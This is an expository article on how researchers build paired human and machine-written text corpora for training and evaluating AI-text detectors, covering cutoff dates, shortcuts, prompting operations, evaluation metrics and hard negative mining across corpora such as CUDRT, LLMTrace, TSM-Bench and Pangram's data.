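# Building labelled corpora of human, AI and mixed texts for training AI-text detectors

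## Why training data for detectors has to be manufactured

An AI-text detector is a program that estimates whether a person or a language model wrote a given text. Teachers run student essays through detectors, and Wikipedia's volunteer editors could use them to catch machine-written contributions. In the notation of *TSM-Bench* (Quaremba, Black and colleagues, 2026), a set of tests that mimics Wikipedia editing, a detector uses a function f to give each text x a score f(x). It labels x as machine-written if the score is at least a threshold τ and as human-written if it is lower. Finding a good f and a sensible τ is difficult, and researchers need texts whose authorship they already know to do either.

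A trained detector learns from labelled examples of human and machine text, while a zero-shot detector relies on statistics from an existing language model. The most familiar of these is perplexity, which measures how improbable the words of a text are under that model; machine-written text tends to have low perplexity. A zero-shot detector needs no training texts, but setting its threshold still takes labelled ones. Zero-shot detectors can also perform much worse. In *LLMTrace*, a corpus of English and Russian texts, Tolstykh, Tsybina and colleagues (2025) compared the two kinds on a measure where 1 is perfect. The best zero-shot detector scored 0.69 and their own trained detector scored 0.99. Their detector was trained on texts from the same corpus, so the gap on unfamiliar texts is probably smaller.

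### Readers cannot supply the labels

Most readers are bad at telling machine-written texts from human ones, so labels made by reading the texts would be unreliable. In *MAGE* (2024), a corpus with machine texts from 27 language models, called generators, Li, Li and colleagues found that human annotators recognised 61% of the human texts and 48% of the machine texts, an average of 54.5% where guessing gives 50%. ChatGPT, given the same task, got the same average by labelling nearly everything human.

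Newer studies also mostly find that people struggle to tell AI text from human text. *Is it Cake or is it AI?* (Ramos, 2026) reviewed 30 studies from 2025 and 2026. Only two of its 24 results on text showed accuracy clearly above 50%. In one, 576 Hungarian readers named the right author for 66% of stories. In the other, participants who knew beforehand that their chat partner might be a machine judged correctly 85% of the time, against 52% for those who did not.

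That count of two comes from a strict test, because Ramos calculated the margins of error from the number of raters, not the number of texts they judged. With only two raters, the interval would reach down to about 34% even if both were perfect, so the study could not clear 50%. Two of the studies had two raters. In one, they identified machine-written personal statements for a physical therapy programme with 97% and 99% accuracy. In the other, two expert poets both picked out the machine-written poem. *Is This Book AI-Generated?* (2026) cites a similar split in earlier work, with accuracy of 50–52% across six experiments with 4,600 participants but high accuracy on non-fiction among people who use language models for writing every day.

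Some readers can tell AI writing from human writing, at least in some kinds of text, but they are a poor source of labels. Researchers can identify these readers only by testing them on texts of known origin, so they need those texts first. A detector trained on readers' verdicts also learns to reproduce their mistakes.

There is also a limit that no amount of skill removes. Schnell (2026), in *Who Wrote This?*, describes detection as reasoning backward from a finished string of words to the process behind it, with no chance to ask the writer anything. Suppose human and machine texts are equally common, and suppose a judge knows exactly how probable every possible text is under each source. The best this judge can do is pick the likelier source each time, and the average error is then

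½ × (1 − TV)

where TV, the total variation distance, measures how far apart the two sources are. It is 0 if both produce the same texts with the same probabilities and 1 if no text could come from both. At a TV of 0.9 the ideal judge is still wrong 5% of the time. Real writing is messier than this, since, as Schnell stresses, neither human nor machine prose comes from one fixed source. But the formula has a practical consequence for anyone building a corpus. Whoever chooses the human texts and prompts the models also fixes how far apart the two classes are, and so how good any detector can look on them.

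A training corpus needs a record of how each text was produced. Few texts found online have one, so researchers mostly generate the machine-written half themselves.

### Dating the human texts

Researchers can easily label the machine-written texts because they ran the model that produced them. They usually did not see the human texts being written, so they rely on dates. A text from before fluent language models were common almost certainly has a human author.

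How early to set the cutoff date for human text is a judgement call. *Technical Report on the Pangram AI-Generated Text Classifier* (Emi and Spero, 2024) describes the training data for a commercial detector from Pangram Labs. Its roughly 28 million human documents come only from datasets dated 2021 or earlier, to avoid including machine text mislabelled as human. This cutoff leaves a small risk, since some users, though not many, already had access to GPT-3. Perrone and Romano (2026) get similar protection in *ARB*, a corpus for testing detectors on rewritten text, by drawing their human texts from three collections that researchers released in 2018 and 2019.

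Later texts would be more current but riskier to label as human. Quaremba and colleagues cite an estimate that roughly 5% of new Wikipedia articles may be AI-generated, and a corpus that included them all as human would mislabel any AI-generated ones.

Old texts have drawbacks too. If the human reviews discuss phones from 2012 and the machine reviews discuss this year's, a detector can learn to separate them by the age of the phone instead of by how they were written. Language models have also trained on much of the old public text, so they assign it high probability. Emi and Spero point out that perplexity-based detectors fail on documents such as the Declaration of Independence for this reason. A corpus of well-known old prose can therefore make zero-shot detectors look worse than they would on new student essays.

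### Shortcuts, and why texts come in pairs

If researchers simply collect some human texts and generate some machine ones, the two sets can differ in ways unrelated to authorship, such as length. Suppose the human reviews in a corpus average 300 words and the machine reviews 120. The rule "under 200 words means machine" will score very well on that corpus, but it will flag a customer who writes three sentences and pass any machine review whose user asked for 300 words.

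A feature like this, which separates the classes in a corpus without reflecting who wrote the texts, is a shortcut. Length is the easiest one to see. Emi and Spero also list a model's default topics and level of sophistication, and they warn that a classifier will use stock openings such as "Sure, here is an essay about" as its only evidence. Formatting can be a shortcut too.

Predictable wording can also mislead a detector. In a 2023 experiment that Schnell recounts, Weixin Liang and colleagues ran seven detectors on 91 human-written English essays by non-native speakers, and on average the detectors flagged 61.3% of them as AI-written. When the researchers had ChatGPT enrich the vocabulary, the rate fell to 11.6%, so AI editing made the essays look more human. Low perplexity, meaning more predictable wording, was generally associated with machine writing, but also with writing in a second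 language. Emi and Spero included 165,000 texts by second-language writers in their data pool, and in 2024 they reported that their detector flagged none of the same 91 essays, which they had kept out of training.

The usual defence is to pair each human text with a machine text that matches it in subject and often in length or style. Emi and Spero call these machine texts "synthetic mirrors". For a human review, the model is prompted to write a review of the same business with the same star rating and about the same number of words. The human text that supplies these details is the source text. In the invented example, every 300-word review would have a machine counterpart of roughly 300 words, so the length rule would do no better than chance. The detector would have to rely on some other difference, and the hope is that it would be a difference in style.

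Tolstykh and colleagues pair texts by theme for this reason. They also put all texts on one topic in the same portion of the data (training, validation or test), so that a detector can't rely on recognising topics from training when it is tested.

Pairing human and AI texts removes only the shortcuts that the corpus builders thought of. Length can still differ within a pair, because models follow length instructions loosely. Quaremba and colleagues also found that detectors trained on the output of plain prompts, such as "write an article about machine learning", overfit to superficial traces of machine generation. A corpus can therefore match its pairs on subject and still be too easy to classify.

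### What researchers ask the models to do

An operation is the request that turns a source text into a machine text. In the most common operation, creation, the model writes a new text from a title, a question, an opening or some other detail of the source. The model can also summarise or expand the source. Rewriting means rewording a human text while keeping its meaning, and polishing is the lightest form of rewriting. Restyling means changing the style of a text that a model has already written, for instance to make it sound more human.

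Corpora use different names for these operations. In LLMTrace, "Delete" covers summarising and simplifying, and "Update" means restyling. *Towards Reliable Detection of LLM-Generated Texts* (Tao, Chen and colleagues, 2024) introduced CUDRT, a Chinese and English corpus whose name stands for create, update, delete, rewrite and translate.

How a text should be labelled depends on what the model did. If a model writes an essay from a title, few people would object to calling the result machine-written. If it rewords a paragraph that a person wrote, the ideas are human but the wording is not, and researchers disagree about the label. Some corpora also contain texts that mix human and machine wording. A single label is too coarse for these, so LLMTrace adds span labels, which record the characters at which each machine-written part begins and ends.

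### Measuring a detector

Accuracy is the share of all texts that the detector labels correctly. It can make a useless detector look good if one class is larger. About 60% of the texts in LLMTrace's main set are machine-written, so a detector that labelled every text as machine-written would be about 60% accurate.

F1 combines precision, the share of flagged texts that are machine-written, with recall, the share of machine-written texts that the detector flags. The formula is 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall), so F1 is high only if both precision and recall are high. The program that always answers "machine" would get an F1 of 0.75 for machine texts and 0 for human ones, which is a good reason to report the two scores separately, as Tolstykh and colleagues do.

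AUROC is the chance that a detector gives a randomly chosen machine text a higher score than a randomly chosen human text. A perfect detector gets 1.0 and random guessing gets 0.5. AUROC does not depend on the detector's threshold, which makes it convenient but sometimes misleading. In 2024 the best detector that Li and colleagues tested had an AUROC of 0.93 on subject areas absent from its training data, but at the threshold it used, it labelled 62% of the human texts there as machine-written.

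Recall at 1% false positives is the share of machine texts a detector catches when its threshold is set to wrongly flag 1% of human texts. Emi and Spero prefer this measure because a detector can otherwise catch more machine texts just by lowering its threshold and wrongly flagging more human texts. It can also show differences that are hard to see in F1 scores. The two English detectors that Tolstykh and colleagues trained had F1 scores of 0.986 and 0.972 on machine texts, but at 1% false positives the better one missed 2.1% of machine texts and the other missed 5.9%.

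When few essays are machine-written, even a low false-positive rate can make most of a detector's accusations wrong. Schnell imagines 10,000 essays, 100 of them machine-written, and a detector that catches 95% of machine essays and wrongly flags 5% of human ones. It flags 95 machine essays and 495 human ones, so only about 16% of its accusations are right. With a false-positive rate of 1%, it would wrongly flag 99 human essays, and about half of its accusations would be right. If 5,000 of the essays were machine-written, the original detector's accusations would be right 95% of the time. Many corpora are closer to that last case than to a classroom where cheating is rare, so detectors' scores on them can overstate how often an accusation would be right in such a classroom.

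### Five corpora

Much of the evidence on how to build such data comes from five projects. Pangram's data trains a commercial product, ARB and TSM-Bench are mainly for testing detectors, and LLMTrace and CUDRT are meant for both training and testing.

| Corpus | Year and maker | Size | Languages | Generators | Operations | Label |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CUDRT | 2024, journal version 2026; Tao, Chen and colleagues | 20,370 sets of texts in the Chinese portion that a 2026 contest reused | Chinese, English | GPT-4, Qwen, ChatGLM and Baichuan in that portion | Create, update, delete, rewrite, translate | Human or machine |
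| Pangram's training data | 2024; Emi and Spero, Pangram Labs | Pool of about 28 million human texts; training began with 360,000 examples | English, others added in July 2024 | Eight in the company's own benchmark, GPT-4 among them | Create | Human or machine |
| LLMTrace | 2025; Tolstykh and colleagues, SaluteDev | About 249,000 English and 340,000 Russian texts, plus 79,342 with span labels | English, Russian | 38 | Create, summarise, expand, restyle; mixed texts | Human or machine; character-level spans |
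| TSM-Bench | 2026; Quaremba and colleagues, King's College London and Wikimedia Foundation | 152,910 machine texts | English, Portuguese, Vietnamese | Six, including GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 Flash | Create, continue, summarise, rewrite in a neutral tone | Human or machine |
| ARB | 2026; Perrone and Romano, University of Naples Federico II | 23,400 texts from 1,800 sources | English | Four small open models | Create; rewrite human text; rewrite machine text | Four matched versions of each source |

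The corpora in the table all rely on older generators. Even ARB, from July 2026, uses models from 2024, and the newest models LLMTrace names are from 2025. Scores on these corpora therefore give little direct evidence of how well a detector handles text from the strongest models of late 2026.

CUDRT also shows that labels can be wrong even when the procedure for producing the texts is known. The organisers of a detection contest at NLPCC (2026), a conference on natural language processing, adapted part of it as training data with three classes: human, machine-generated and machine-refined. Entrants noticed that about 2,000 samples repeated the human text word for word with "123" added at the end, and that some "refined" texts in the Chinese set were wholly in English. The organisers confirmed that both faults came from CUDRT and left the teams to clean the data. A detector trained on such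 samples may learn to treat "123", or ordinary human prose, as a sign of machine writing.

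## Prompting a model to write a new text on the same subject

In creation, the simplest of the operations, the corpus builder puts some details of a human text into a prompt and labels the model's reply as machine-written. The most important choice is which details to include. A prompt with only the title fixes just the subject, while one that lists every fact in the text leaves the model little to vary but the wording.

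*TEXTMACHINA* (Sarvazyan, González and Franco-Salvador, 2024) describes a program that automates these steps. It can extract material from a human text in eleven ways, for example by taking its title, the people and places it names, its noun phrases, or its first few words or sentences. Users can generate a small sample and read it before paying for a whole corpus, which helps them catch flawed output. In one example from the paper, the human text is a three-sentence review of a microwave, while the machine text opens with an apology for being an AI language model, then praises a hotel after a wedding weekend, switches to Spanish and breaks into a numbered list. A detector trained on such pairs could separate them without learning anything about how a model writes a competent review.

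### Titles, questions and star ratings

An invented review can show what changes as the prompt carries more. A customer gives Hartley's Cycles three stars under the heading "Fixed it, eventually" and writes 54 words:

> Took my daughter's bike in on a Tuesday, they said Thursday, got it back the Monday after. Brakes are great now, fair play. But nobody rang, and when I turned up on the Friday the lad at the counter couldn't find the ticket. £38. I'd use them again if I wasn't in a hurry.

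The simplest prompts give the model only a title. Quaremba and colleagues quote one from MAGE that asks for a news article with a given headline. For their own generic comparison texts, they asked for a Wikipedia article of at least 250 words with a given title. *Triospect* (Bao, Rong and colleagues, 2026) still uses this approach, with six models writing from the same titles or prompts as human texts from four sources.

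A model given only the review title "Fixed it, eventually" might write about a boiler or a laptop, at any length and in any mood. A detector could then tell the human and AI reviews apart by their subject. An encyclopaedia title such as "Bicycle brake" would work much better because it names the subject. The same prompt template can therefore produce a well-matched pair in one genre and a poorly matched one in another.

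When the human text is an answer to a question, the same question can serve as the prompt, which keeps the subject the same without giving the model the human answer. *Towards Reliable Detection of LLM-Generated Texts* describes this method for CUDRT, whose builders took 1,250 question-and-answer pairs from each of four fields (community forums, wiki-style knowledge, medicine and finance) and had models answer the same questions. The prompts also assigned a role, such as a doctor who answers patients' queries, which the builders say made the models more likely to answer and improved the answers. However, the role may also affect the style of the answers. If the machine answers all sound like a consultation and the human ones like a forum, a detector can learn that difference in setting.

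For this example, Pangram's prompt for reviews would ask for a three-star review of Hartley's Cycles in about 54 words. The generated review would then match the original in subject, verdict and rough length. But the prompt leaves out the Tuesday, the £38 and the missing ticket, so the model must invent such details or omit them. If it mostly omits them, the absence of prices and weekdays becomes a good clue to machine authorship, though the lack of detail in the prompt is as much a cause as the model. If a customer typed in what had happened and asked for a review, the result would include the details, and a detector that had learned to rely on vagueness would probably miss it.

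Many student essays have no title, so Emi and Spero sometimes have the model supply one. They show it the essay, ask for only a title, then ask for an essay of about the same length with that title. A title made this way probably describes the essay better than a vague title from a human writer would. However, both requests are in the same conversation, so the original essay is still in the model's context when it writes the new one, and it can borrow far more than the title. A builder who wants the title to be the only link has to send the second request in a new conversation.

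### Continuing a human opening

A prompt can also include some of the human author's own sentences. For the bicycle review, the builder would supply the first sentence and ask the model to continue to about 54 words. The opening sets the voice, which is clipped and conversational and drops the "I" before the verb. Emi and Spero use openings because an opening steers the model towards the original's style and makes the pair harder to tell apart. A detector would have to rely on differences in the continuation, perhaps a tidier ending than "if I wasn't in a hurry".

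Guo, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *On the Salience of Low-Probability Tokens for AI-Generated Text Detection*, test a zero-shot detector on texts of this kind. They have a model continue the first 30 tokens (roughly twenty English words) of each human text. The sixteen generators include GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Flash. For three of the seven datasets, the prompt also sets a role, such as finance expert, and asks for about 200 words that start exactly with the human opening.

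CUDRT removes the last 25%, 50% or 75% of news articles and academic papers and has the model write the missing part, up to the original character count. The news articles are 1,000 to 2,000 words long, so when only 25% is removed, the model has at least 750 words of human prose to imitate.

A continued text has two authors, a human and a model, which complicates its label. Guo and colleagues label the whole text machine-written, including the human opening. The opening makes up about a tenth of a 200-word text, and it can't help distinguish the human and machine versions because both start with it. It may still make their scores less distinct, because the detector uses only the least probable 7% to 13% of a text's tokens, and a few surprising words from the opening could account for several of those.

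Quaremba and colleagues keep much more human text. In their paragraph-continuation task, the first half of each paragraph is human, but they deliberately label the whole paragraph as machine-written to test detectors on blended text. This label suits a detector meant to flag any text a model helped to write. It is poorly suited to training a detector of machine wording, because a person wrote half the words in every positive example. If a corpus used CUDRT's lightest setting and kept the human opening in each text, three quarters of a text labelled machine-written would be human.

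TEXTMACHINA removes the opening from both versions. Removing it from the machine text alone would create a new shortcut, because only the machine texts would start partway through. With both cut, each text continues the same missing opening, and in the running example a detector would have to distinguish the last 37 words of the review from the model's alternative. The label is then accurate. However, short texts become even shorter, and the detector trains on passages that start in the middle, unlike most essays and reviews people submit. In one part of LLMTrace, Tolstykh and colleagues instead keep the opening and add a span label for the machine-written remainder.

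### Adding questions and retrieved passages

A description of how people built a corpus doesn't show whether a fuller prompt made better training data. To find out, someone would have to train the same detector on two corpora that differ only in the prompt, then test both versions on texts from elsewhere. Quaremba and colleagues ran a simpler comparison when choosing the prompts for TSM-Bench. They had GPT-4o mini write counterparts to the same human paragraphs with three different prompts, and measured how closely each result resembled the original. They used 270 human texts for each task and language.

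The minimal prompt gives the titles of the Wikipedia article and section, and a word limit. The middle prompt also includes as many as ten questions that GPT-4o wrote after reading the human paragraph. For a paragraph on neural networks, one might be "What inspired neural networks?" The fullest prompt adds passages from the web, a technique called retrieval-augmented generation. A program searches Google for each question, downloads pages from the top ten results and cuts them into chunks. It converts the chunks and the question into embeddings, which are lists of numbers that represent meaning, and adds the two chunks closest to each question to the prompt.

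To score the results, Quaremba and colleagues used two standard measures of shared wording. BLEU takes the word sequences in the machine text, from single words up to runs of four, and finds what share of them also occur in the human text. If p₁ to p₄ are the shares for runs of one to four words, then

BLEU = B × (p₁ × p₂ × p₃ × p₄)^¼

where B is a penalty that falls below 1 when the machine text is shorter than the human one. ROUGE-L looks for the longest series of words that appears in both texts in the same order, with gaps allowed. Dividing the length of that series by the number of words in the machine text gives a precision P, and dividing it by the number in the human text gives a recall R. The score is 2PR ÷ (P + R). Both measures reach 1 for identical texts.

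Suppose the human wrote "nobody rang and the lad couldn't find the ticket" and the model wrote "nobody called and the staff couldn't find my ticket". Each has nine words, and six of them match in order, so ROUGE-L is 6/9, or 0.67. BLEU is 0, because it multiplies the match rates for runs of different lengths, and the two texts share no run of three words. BLEU is harsh on short texts, and even two paragraphs with a low score can mean much the same thing.

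These are the results for the opening paragraphs of English Wikipedia sections:

| Prompt | BLEU | ROUGE-L | Similarity of meaning (BERTScore) | Factual agreement (QAFactEval) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Titles only | 0.02 | 0.17 | 0.76 | 0.06 |
| Titles and questions | 0.22 | 0.44 | 0.88 | 0.25 |
| Titles, questions and web passages | 0.25 | 0.47 | 0.88 | 0.38 |

Text from the fullest prompt scored 0.25 on BLEU and 0.47 on ROUGE-L, up 0.23 and about 0.3 from the barest prompt. Nearly all of the gain in shared wording came from adding the questions, while the web passages mainly improved the facts. The pattern was the same for Portuguese and Vietnamese, and for continued paragraphs.

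The meaning of the higher scores is less clear. GPT-4o saw the human paragraph when it wrote the questions, so the prompt included some of that paragraph's content and perhaps its phrasing. A web search for the answers could also return the Wikipedia paragraph or one of its many copies. Part of the overlap may therefore be copying. That isn't necessarily bad for training a detector, but a machine text that contains copied human sentences has the same labelling problem as a human text that a model has continued.

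A closer match is not necessarily more realistic. Quaremba and colleagues based their tasks on surveys of how Wikipedia editors use language models, and an editor may well have questions and sources to work from. A student who types one line and pastes the reply into an essay is using something like the minimal prompt. A corpus made only with the fullest prompt would contain no texts of that kind, which must be common. Existing detectors scored lower on the finished TSM-Bench texts than on articles generated from a bare title, but the two sets of texts differed in more than the prompt.

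### Matching the facts and the style

Web passages would not help with the bicycle review, since no website records what happened at the counter that Friday. The builder would have to take the facts from the review itself: in on Tuesday, promised for Thursday, back on Monday, good brakes, no phone call, lost ticket, £38, and the customer would return if not in a hurry. The prompt could also mention the short sentences, the dropped "I" and the grudging "fair play". The model would then have everything in the review except its sentences, so a detector could learn only from the wording, the rhythm and the order of events, and creating a new text would be close to rewriting the review.

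Laubrock (2026), in *Represented but misread*, used prompts of this kind to make AI counterparts to German human texts for a study of whether language models recognise machine writing. The human texts were a local journalist's newspaper articles, which were probably not in any model's training data because they were not available in digital form. Gemma 4 read each article and listed its topic, names, places, dates, numbers, length and number of paragraphs. It also drew up a profile of the journalist's style from the other articles. GPT-5.4 then wrote a new article that had to include all the key facts and match the original's length and number of paragraphs.

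Some of the new articles used only the facts, and others also followed the style profile. Laubrock also had the styled articles revised to remove nine giveaways that students had spotted in a sample, such as dashes, lists of exactly three items, effusive closing sentences and too few numbers. This matches the new articles to the originals far more closely than prompting with a title or a star rating does.

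Prompting a model to write on the same subject did not make the human and AI newspaper texts hard to tell apart. A simple classifier that used only the frequencies of words and word pairs reached an AUROC of at least 0.99. Topic cannot explain the score, because Laubrock, like LLMTrace, kept all versions of an article in the same data split.

One journalist wrote the human articles, which weakens the result, because a classifier that had learned only that person's habits could also score almost perfectly. The set was also small, with 103 segments from 14 articles, and confidentiality prevents anyone else from checking it. Laubrock's other corpora ease these concerns a little. On summaries of 119 textbook chapters in biology, psychology and business, each paired with a ChatGPT summary, the same kind of classifier again reached at least 0.99. On students' chat messages, it reached about 0.89.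 For most of those, the models had seen other messages by the same student as a guide to style, but Laubrock also cut every message to its first 25 words, which gives a classifier much less text to use.

The classifiers did not transfer well from one corpus to another. Laubrock trained further classifiers, called probes, on the internal activations of language models as they read the newspaper texts. When applied unchanged to the chats, the probes tended to rank the human messages as more machine-like than the machine ones. In the Gemma 3 models, the typical AUROC was about 0.37, which is worse than guessing. Some features that marked machine text in the news apparently marked human text in the chats. Probes trained on chats did better on news, at roughly 0.60 to 0.73. Close matching within a corpus therefore doesn't guarantee that a detector will learn something general about machine writing.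 This is a reason to build pairs in many genres, and perhaps to worry less about perfecting them in one.

### Choosing which human texts to pair

A builder with millions of human texts also has to choose which ones to pair with an AI text. Generating a synthetic mirror for every text in Pangram's pool would have cost Emi and Spero too much and brought little benefit. When they trained detectors on increasingly large random samples, performance levelled off at around 40,000 texts per genre, and accuracy stayed below 98% even with a million texts in total. Their explanation is that most pairs are so easy that the detector learns almost nothing from them after the first few.

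They therefore let the detector's mistakes choose the texts, a method they call hard negative mining with synthetic mirrors:

1. Draw a random sample of human texts, generate a counterpart for each, and train a first detector on both.
2. Run that detector over the whole pool of human texts and collect those that it wrongly flags as machine-written.
3. Take a random selection of these, up to 10,000 per genre, and generate a counterpart for each.
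4. Add the flagged human texts and their counterparts to the training set and train the detector again.
5. Repeat for as long as the new detector is better than the last.

Adding the machine-written counterparts matters as much as adding the flagged human texts. Suppose the first detector flags a human review that reads "Great service, friendly staff, highly recommend!" If the builder adds only that review and others like it to the training data, the next detector may learn that bland enthusiasm is human. If the builder also adds a machine-written five-star review of the same business, the detector can't use blandness to tell the two apart and has to find a finer difference.

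The evidence that the method works comes from Pangram, which sells detectors. On about four million human texts that Emi and Spero had kept out of the process, the share wrongly flagged fell from 2.29% to 0.02%. It fell from 5.34% to 0.05% for Wikipedia and from 1.81% to 0.02% for reviews. The detector is unlikely to have improved simply by flagging fewer texts, because Emi and Spero also reported that it caught more than 97% of the texts from each of eight generators at a 1% false positive rate.

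Their comparison covers only the detector before and after mining. The later detector was trained on more texts, harder texts and new counterparts, so the comparison doesn't show how much each contributed. The experiment with random samples suggests that more texts alone would not have been enough. No similar experiment separates the effect of the flagged texts from that of their counterparts, which would require a version trained on the flagged texts alone.

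Some of the figures also seem inconsistent. Emi and Spero write that performance did not change on student essays, where they did no mining, but their table shows the false positive rate there falling from 0.75% to 0.04%. For email, which they kept out of training entirely, the table shows a fall from 6.60% to zero, but elsewhere they report 0.8% for the full collection of emails from the energy company Enron.

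The company used the same mirror prompts and search for false positives in *DAMAGE* (Masrour, Emi and Spero, 2025), with counterparts from many versions of GPT, Claude, Llama, Mistral and Gemini. It left out base models, which have not been trained to follow instructions, because they write noticeably worse and few people use them.

Mining hard examples requires a large pool of human texts, because an already accurate detector misclassifies few of them. The 2024 pool held 15 million reviews but only 23,000 pieces of student writing, too few for mining. Student essays were therefore the only genre in the training data without hard examples of its own.

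## Prompting a model to summarise, expand or rewrite an existing text

Many people use language models to shorten, lengthen or improve the wording of a text they already have. Corpus builders imitate this by putting the whole human text in the prompt with an instruction such as "summarise this post in 50 words". The reply keeps some of the person's facts and sometimes whole sentences, so it is harder to say who wrote it than when a model works from a title.

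The builder chooses a human text, sends it to a model with an instruction and usually a target length, and stores the reply with a label. Recording which human text each reply came from lets the builder keep both versions in the same split of the data. *DeBERTa-Sentinel* (2026) describes a corpus in which GPT, Llama and Claude models paraphrased web texts, and each paraphrase has the same identifier as its original. The paper reports about 28,000 paraphrases, but its counts by model add up to only 14,297.

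### What the corpora call each operation

Corpora can use the same category name for quite different operations. "Update" means restyling in LLMTrace but polishing or expanding a human text in CUDRT. Merging the two corpora by category name would group lightly corrected news articles with restyled machine text.

*LLM-as-a-Coauthor* (Zhang, Gao and colleagues, 2024) introduced MixSet, which contains 3,600 texts that combine human and machine work. *DetectRL-X* (Wu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) applied the same three kinds of revision to human and machine texts in eight languages. *C-HAT-Bench* (Yang, Luo and colleagues, 2026) linked 5,000 human-written Chinese texts to more than 240,000 versions by six models, including GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.5 Flash.

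| What the model does | CUDRT | LLMTrace | MixSet | DetectRL-X | C-HAT-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Summarises a human text | Delete (Summary) | Delete | – | – | – |
| Condenses or simplifies a human text | Delete (Refine) | Delete | – | Condensing | – |
| Expands a human text | Update (Expand) | Expand | – | Expanding | – |
| Polishes a human text | Update (Polish) | – | Polish | Polishing | Light rewriting |
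| Rewrites a human text | Rewrite | – | Rewrite | – | Deep rewriting |
| Translates a human text | Translate | – | – | – | – |
| Revises a machine text | – | Update | Humanize | Polishing, expanding, condensing, paraphrasing | – |

CUDRT separates summarising from condensing by length. A condensed text must be 80% to 90% as long as the original, so the model can remove repetition and wordy phrases but little else. A summary keeps only the main points. CUDRT summarises only news, because whole academic papers were too long for the models it used.

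The line between polishing and rewriting is less exact. *Towards Reliable Detection of LLM-Generated Texts* defines polishing as minor work, such as correcting grammar and choosing better words. Rewriting can reorganise whole sections or change the tone. It can even change the viewpoint, which is hard to reconcile with the requirement that the new text stay close in meaning to the old one. The category also depends on what the model was asked to do, so if it rearranges half an article when asked to polish it, the output still goes under "Polish".

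To produce the "rewrite" texts in MixSet, Zhang and colleagues had the model extract the key information from the human text and then write a new text from it, which is close to creating a text from a list of facts. The rewritten texts differed from the originals by more characters than texts in which the model had kept the first third and written the rest, but they stayed closer to the originals in meaning.

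Wu and colleagues use a similar two-step method for their ordinary machine texts. A model summarises each human text in one sentence, and a model then writes a new text from that sentence. The new text can keep very little of the original wording, so the process is closer to creation than to rewriting, although the summarising model is given the whole source.

### One paragraph through every operation

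An invented letter to a local newspaper can show what each operation keeps. It is 60 words long:

> The library on Mill Lane shuts at one on Saturdays now. Nobody asked us. I counted nineteen people in there last week at half twelve, most of them kids doing homework, and one old chap who only comes to keep warm. The council says closing early saves £6,000 a year. They spent more than that on the new sign, which has a typo.

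A model that polishes the letter might return this:

> The library on Mill Lane now closes at one o'clock on Saturdays. Nobody consulted us. Last week at half past twelve, I counted nineteen people inside, most of them children doing homework, and one elderly man who only comes for the radiators. The council says the change saves £6,000 a year, but it spent more than that on the new sign, which has a typo.

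Only about ten of the 62 words are new, but they replace some of the most distinctive ones, such as "kids" and "old chap".

Condensing by CUDRT's rule means getting the letter down to between 48 and 54 words. This version has 52:

> The library on Mill Lane now shuts at one on Saturdays, and nobody asked us. Last week at half twelve I counted nineteen people there, mostly kids doing homework, plus one old chap who comes for the radiators. The council says shutting early saves £6,000 a year, but the new sign cost more than that and has a typo.

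The model has added three words: "mostly", "plus" and "cost". A summary changes far more:

> Mill Lane library now closes at one on Saturdays to save £6,000 a year, although a resident counted nineteen people there shortly before closing.

The facts are still the letter writer's, but the model selected which ones to keep. It left out the sign, so the writer's main complaint is missing.

Rewriting keeps nearly all the facts and gives up the phrasing:

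> Our council spent more on a misspelt sign for the Mill Lane library than the £6,000 it expects to save each year by closing the library at one on Saturdays. No one consulted residents. At 12.30 last week, nineteen people were still inside, mainly schoolchildren finishing homework, but also an elderly man who visits only to keep warm.

The model has moved the complaint about the sign to the start and stated what the writer only implied about the radiators. A translation into Chinese would probably keep the original order, but the model would choose all the words.

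An expansion to 300 words might begin:

> Public libraries are far more than places to borrow books. On Mill Lane, the decision to close at one o'clock on Saturdays has deprived families of a warm and welcoming space.

The nineteen people and the £6,000 would appear later in the expanded essay, among paragraphs on literacy and loneliness that the writer never thought of. If a second request then turned this essay into a formal letter to the council, the model would be revising its own prose, and only the facts kept in the expansion would come from the writer.

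| Output | From the person | From the model | Label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Polished | Facts, order, most phrases | About ten words | Machine in CUDRT, mixed in MixSet, refined in DetectRL-X |
| Condensed | Facts, order, nearly every word | The cuts and three words | Machine in CUDRT and LLMTrace, refined in DetectRL-X |
| Summary | The main facts | The selection and most of the wording | Machine in CUDRT and LLMTrace |
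| Rewritten | Facts | Order and most of the wording | Machine in CUDRT, mixed in MixSet |
| Translated | Facts and order | All the wording | Machine in CUDRT |
| Expanded | The starting facts | New claims, structure, most of the wording | Machine in CUDRT and LLMTrace, refined in DetectRL-X |
| Expanded, then restyled | Facts that survived the expansion | Everything else | Machine in LLMTrace |

In MixSet, Zhang and colleagues label mixed texts as machine-written when a detector has two classes, and as a separate class when it has three. C-HAT-Bench puts both polished and rewritten texts in the positive class when a detector judges whole documents.

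Whether or not reworded human text should count as machine-written, its label affects what a detector can learn. In CUDRT, the condensed letter has the same label as the 300-word essay, although 49 of its 52 words are the letter writer's. A detector trained on the letter would have to call it machine-written because of three ordinary words and the absence of some others.

The "refined" label in DetectRL-X has the opposite weakness, because it would cover both the polished letter and the expanded essay. Wu and colleagues added this class because people generally accept a human text that a model has improved and object to one that a model has written. That reasoning suits the letter well but the essay badly, since about four fifths of the essay would be new material.

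### How the instruction changes the result

Prompts for similar operations can preserve very different amounts of the author's writing. For light rewriting, Yang and colleagues tell the model to improve word choice, word order and flow without adding anything or changing the facts, paragraph structure or overall style. For deep rewriting, they also forbid new facts but let the model reorganise sentences and the argument within a paragraph.

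Wu and colleagues instead ask the model to condense or expand each text "in your own style". Yang and colleagues' light rewriting might keep the sentence "Nobody asked us", whereas a model writing in its own style might change it to "Residents were not consulted". The change of style probably makes the result easier to detect. The prompt may also be unrealistic, because people who want a text shortened rarely ask for a new style, although the model may change the style anyway.

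One model, Qwen-Max, made all the polished, expanded and condensed texts in DetectRL-X. Wu and colleagues chose this to keep the quality uniform across languages, but every refined human text may therefore share Qwen-Max's stylistic patterns. A three-class detector could learn to rely on those patterns and miss human texts that another model had refined. Qwen-Max also revised the machine texts, which keep the label "LLM-generated", so including them in training would make the patterns less useful for identifying refined human texts.

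Using many prompts is another way to avoid teaching a detector one narrow style. Li, Hao and colleagues (2024), in *Learning to Rewrite*, took 200 human paragraphs from each of 21 subject areas, had four models rewrite every one, and labelled all the rewrites as AI text. They drew the prompt for each rewrite at random from a list of 200. Some prompts asked only for refinement, while others asked for a more formal, casual or elaborate version.

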